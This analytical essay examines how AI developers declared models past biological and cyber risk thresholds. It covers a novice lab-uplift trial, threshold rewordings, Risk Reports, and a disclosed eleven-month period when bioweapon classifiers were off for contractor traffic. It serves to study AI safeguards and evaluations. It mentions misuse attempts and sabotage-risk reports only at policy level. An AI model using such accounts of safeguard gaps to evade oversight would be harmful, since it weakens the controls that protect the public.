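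This would be harder to do well for AI. Forecasters can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days when they said 30%, but no one learned for certain whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold. The event also needs a clear definition. "A 20% chance that the model can significantly assist novices" means little if nobody knows what counts as significant. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds are often similarly unclear about whether they assume a novice or an expert attacker. It proposes thresholds based on Bayesian networks, which break a risk down into linked events and combine their probabilities. An outsider could then dispute a particular step, such as how often a novice would get the materials, without accepting or rejecting the final figure.

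A company with something to gain could distort its estimate of the probability that a model has reached the threshold, as in Crawford and Sobel's theory. Outside testers who had seen the same evidence could publish their own estimates next to the company's. A wide range, such as 10–40%, would be more honest than a single figure and would still give readers far more information than the label "High".

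### Saying what would remove the label

Anthropic said it might later remove Opus 4's protections, but it did not say what test result would lead it to do so. A more useful statement would have named a test and a date. For example, Anthropic could have promised to withdraw the label if a laboratory trial of a stated size found uplift below a stated figure, and to announce that the model had crossed the threshold if uplift was above a second, higher figure.

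Such a promise would make "cannot rule out" a temporary label, and readers could learn something if the label stayed in place. The company would also find it harder to reinterpret an awkward result afterwards. Some of the details would have to stay secret, but the company could give them to an outside reviewer in advance and publish the rest.

If a trial took a year, most customers would have stopped using the model by the time the result came out, and the company would have little commercial reason to pay for the trial. The promise would work better if it covered every later model with the same label. A low result for the older model would then prompt a new test of its successors, and a high result would count against all of them.

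## What did later tests and later models show about the 2025 labels?

No one has publicly shown whether Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent crossed its threshold. The best evidence, from a laboratory trial that began five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, suggests a modest effect at most. Both companies kept applying the labels to new models, and Anthropic rewrote the thresholds behind its labels.

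### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, about half came from biological sciences, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. These participants were close to the kind of person both companies had in mind when they wrote their thresholds.

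Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use ordinary internet resources and 77 to use those resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Opus 4 and o3, without their safety classifiers. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

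The main measure was whether someone completed three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without them, or more than doubled it.

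The other results look better for the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though most of the differences could be due to chance. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

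Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants' chat transcripts help explain why the gain was so small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. People with models asked for materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

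### What the trial says about the two labels

In Anthropic's planning trial, people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. If the laboratory gain was closer to 1.4 times, written plans probably overstate how much a model helps in practice. Anthropic had set its lower line, an uplift of 2.8 times, with a real-world trial in mind. Both of the intervals above have an upper limit of 2.62, so at face value the uplift from the models of mid-2025 was acceptable.

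The trial was too small to settle whether models help beginners, though. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the central tasks. At the lower success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

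The trial also left out parts of a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants had at most 156 hours to work, whereas Anthropic's threshold assumes funding and up to a year. Small gains at separate stages could multiply. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely at each of four stages, overall success would be nearly four times as likely. This did not visibly happen within the trial, where the pooled estimate for completing all three central tasks was 1.32, but nobody measured the missing stages.

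The evidence about ChatGPT agent is weaker still, because the trial did not include it. GPT-5, which OpenAI also treated as High, became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. ChatGPT agent's main advantage over o3 was finding and combining sources, which may matter more for planning an attack than for keeping cells alive.

Less reassuringly, more than half of the people working without models succeeded at cell culture, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor and which the researchers had expected to be harder. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on hands-on know-how as a barrier, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. If beginners can learn laboratory skills from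 videos, a model that supplies the missing knowledge is more dangerous than the companies' experts assumed. But very few people in the trial completed DNA assembly and virus production, so hands-on know-how is still a real barrier.

The trial makes it somewhat less likely that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Even a precise result might not have settled the question, because Anthropic never said how much help counts as "significantly" assisting someone.

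### A question the companies left open

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove or adjust Opus 4's protections if more testing cleared the model. Its policy updates page, which runs to May 2026, has no entry confirming or withdrawing the finding. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy that contained the CBRN-3 threshold, so its rules no longer required it to determine whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold. By July, Anthropic was promising to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections for its models in general.

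OpenAI's wording hardly changed at first. Three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, it again wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" about GPT-5's reasoning model and was taking "a precautionary approach". In May 2026 it was still "treating" new models as High, a weaker claim than saying it had found them to be High.

Attempts to misuse the models could also provide evidence. Anthropic (2026) reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 it had disrupted several kinds of malicious activity, including biological misuse. According to WDBO, unnamed actors had attempted research with Claude that could have led to biological weapons, and one had asked about making a virus more harmful. So some people do try to misuse the models in this way, as the companies had assumed in their threat models. But a request for help does not show how much the answer would have helped, and Anthropic says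 it disrupted the activity in each case.

### Eleven months without filters

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure, in an August 2026 Risk Report, that the main ASL-3 safeguards were not running for one large group of users. The disclosure undercut the one inference outsiders could seemingly make safely from the May 2025 ASL-3 label, which was that the safeguards were running.

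From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block weapons-related answers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with screening too weak to stop even an amateur attacker. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic.

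Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent in this period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it now thinks it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered. It also raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

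Readers of the 2025 system card could not have discovered this, and apparently neither could most people at Anthropic. The company deserves credit for disclosing it, but the episode shows that a developer can sincerely announce safeguards and be wrong about where they apply.

### How the labels spread

OpenAI gave its next High label in biology to GPT-5's reasoning model, but not to the faster model that answered most questions in the same product. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at ASL-3 that November, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called "a non-trivial decision". Under the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, it has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new kinds. Later declarations include these:

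| Date | Model | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5's reasoning model | Treated as High in biology |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably past the threshold for known weapons |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Treated as High in biology and cybersecurity |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as past the threshold for known weapons |
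| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Past the threshold for known weapons, not the one for new weapons |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as past the threshold for known weapons |

GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's Instant models, which are built for quick answers, to carry the High label. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity label is based on how the model performed at a very high reasoning effort setting, while users get it at a low one. Even at the higher setting, it did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking, the reasoning model in the same family.

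Testing this way makes sense because someone might get better work out of the model than OpenAI intended. But it makes the label a poor description of the product. In July 2025 OpenAI had labelled ChatGPT agent together with the browser and other tools that users would have.

Two of the biology tests did not help distinguish between the models either, because every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the typical expert on virology troubleshooting and scored below the experts' consensus on laboratory protocols. In the statement announcing the biology label, OpenAI no longer mentions definitive evidence and says only that it is treating the launch as High and activating the safeguards.

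Once nearly every new model has a label, readers learn almost nothing from seeing it on another one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 19 out of 20 new models are rated High. Learning that a particular model is High then provides only 0.07 bits of information, while learning that it is not High provides 4.3 bits. If half of the models were High, either result would provide 1 bit.

The missing label therefore stands out, but there are several possible reasons for it. The model may be weak, the developer may have better tests, or nobody may have tested it properly. On the automation of AI research, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 Instant has no "plausible chance" of reaching High, which is more informative than a missing label alone.

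In May 2026 OpenAI's system card still linked to the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, so the company was sorting much better models with the same scale. For its strongest models, the useful question was now whether they had reached Critical, the level above High. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it believed Astra had reached Critical in hacking, which distinguished Astra from the other models in a way another High label could not have.

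### Doing the work without the label

The same doubt arose about other kinds of risk. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain what risks a model with goals of its own might pose and how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic declared that the model had not crossed, but it did much of this extra work anyway. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When the evidence about Opus 4 was unclear, Anthropic had acted as if that model had crossed a threshold. Someone comparing only the two declarations would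 think Anthropic found the evidence about Opus 4.6 much more reassuring than it did.

### The threshold for new weapons

CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, closely resembles the old CBRN-3. It still concerns help for people with a basic technical background, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons, and only those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

The higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team design and use a new weapon without having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

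On 26 May 2026, Anthropic narrowed the threshold from models that could "significantly help" such attackers to those that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise. Anthropic said the new wording would better track the threat it was worried about. According to The Next Web, the August Risk Report said that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Some of them may well have met the old threshold, on a plain reading of its wording.

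The new wording has some merit. Almost any good research tool helps a skilled team significantly, so a threshold based on significant help would soon cover every strong model, and people would learn as little from it as they now do from OpenAI's High label. But Anthropic narrowed the threshold just as its models were approaching it, and the company itself judged whether they had reached it.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), worries about looking only at whether a model can replace an expert, because a weapons team might need help with just one or two difficult steps. He no longer takes thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. He would still like companies to honour an inconvenient threshold, since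 "that is what commitments are for", but he thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good release decisions.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic believed Claude Mythos 5 could not replace human experts in developing such weapons, but found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use it to do so. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. The group MCNAIR, in a review of the public evidence, noted that this judgement depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of was an RNA design task that Anthropic had introduced in May. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's August rating of the biological risk as low but not negligible was reasonable for now. But he thought the tests of Mythos 5 seemed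 to show a lot of uplift, and that Anthropic had responded partly by moving the goalposts.

Anthropic declared that Mythos 5 was below the higher threshold, but its conduct suggests more concern than that verdict does. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, and says it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked" because skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research and several governments probably have active weapons programmes. In 2025 the classifiers on Opus 4 had blocked only a narrow range of questions. Turning away nearly everyone who works in biology loses a company business, so it is better evidence of concern than the earlier classifiers, which cost the company little.

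### Risk Reports

Anthropic now gives its overall view of the danger in its Risk Reports. Under its current policy, each report must also discuss whether the models have crossed a threshold, whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and how the safeguards have changed since the last report.

The August report gives probabilities, which the 2025 declarations did not. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that any one capable group would try to make a new weapon, a 1–10% chance that each attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance that a finished weapon would be used within a decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz cites run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the combined risk from ten such groups.

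Readers can dispute numbers like these individually, as Mowshowitz does. He thinks national governments are much more likely to try than Anthropic assumes, and that an accidental release is also more likely. He also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps, which is what the thresholds are supposed to be about. A fixed range of 1–10% doesn't reflect that.

Anthropic's verbal ratings are vaguer. In August it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Yet it maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Even on a scale with more steps, readers still have to work out how much of a rating reflects evidence and how much reflects caution.

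Outsiders can now examine some of the reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original review and an updated one, which allowed for changes it expected in the public version. The review was much more thorough than any check outsiders could make of the 2025 labels, but it did not cover biology. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

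### A danger that others could check

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to *Section 1* of a set of published notes on the model's system card, Anthropic restricted access because of the model's hacking abilities, not because its Responsible Scaling Policy required it. The model had also probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, according to *Section 2*, but that led to no comparable restriction.

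The Next Web reported that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software weaknesses, had found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Outsiders can't easily verify the total, but the people who maintain a program can check a reported flaw by reproducing and fixing it, without needing access to the model or trust in Anthropic. They also have good reason to complain if the report is wrong.

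There is no similar test in biology, because a developer cannot safely publish a design for a dangerous virus and nobody can make people immune to it overnight. The nearest safe substitute is a laboratory trial. The one with 153 novices took eight weeks, produced nine successes and was published half a year later.

Real flaws show what the model can do, which neither 2025 declaration established. But even thousands of them would not show how much the model helps an amateur attacker, who would still have to turn them into a working attack. Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, so the company made its most easily checked claim about a dangerous capability without declaring that any threshold had been crossed.
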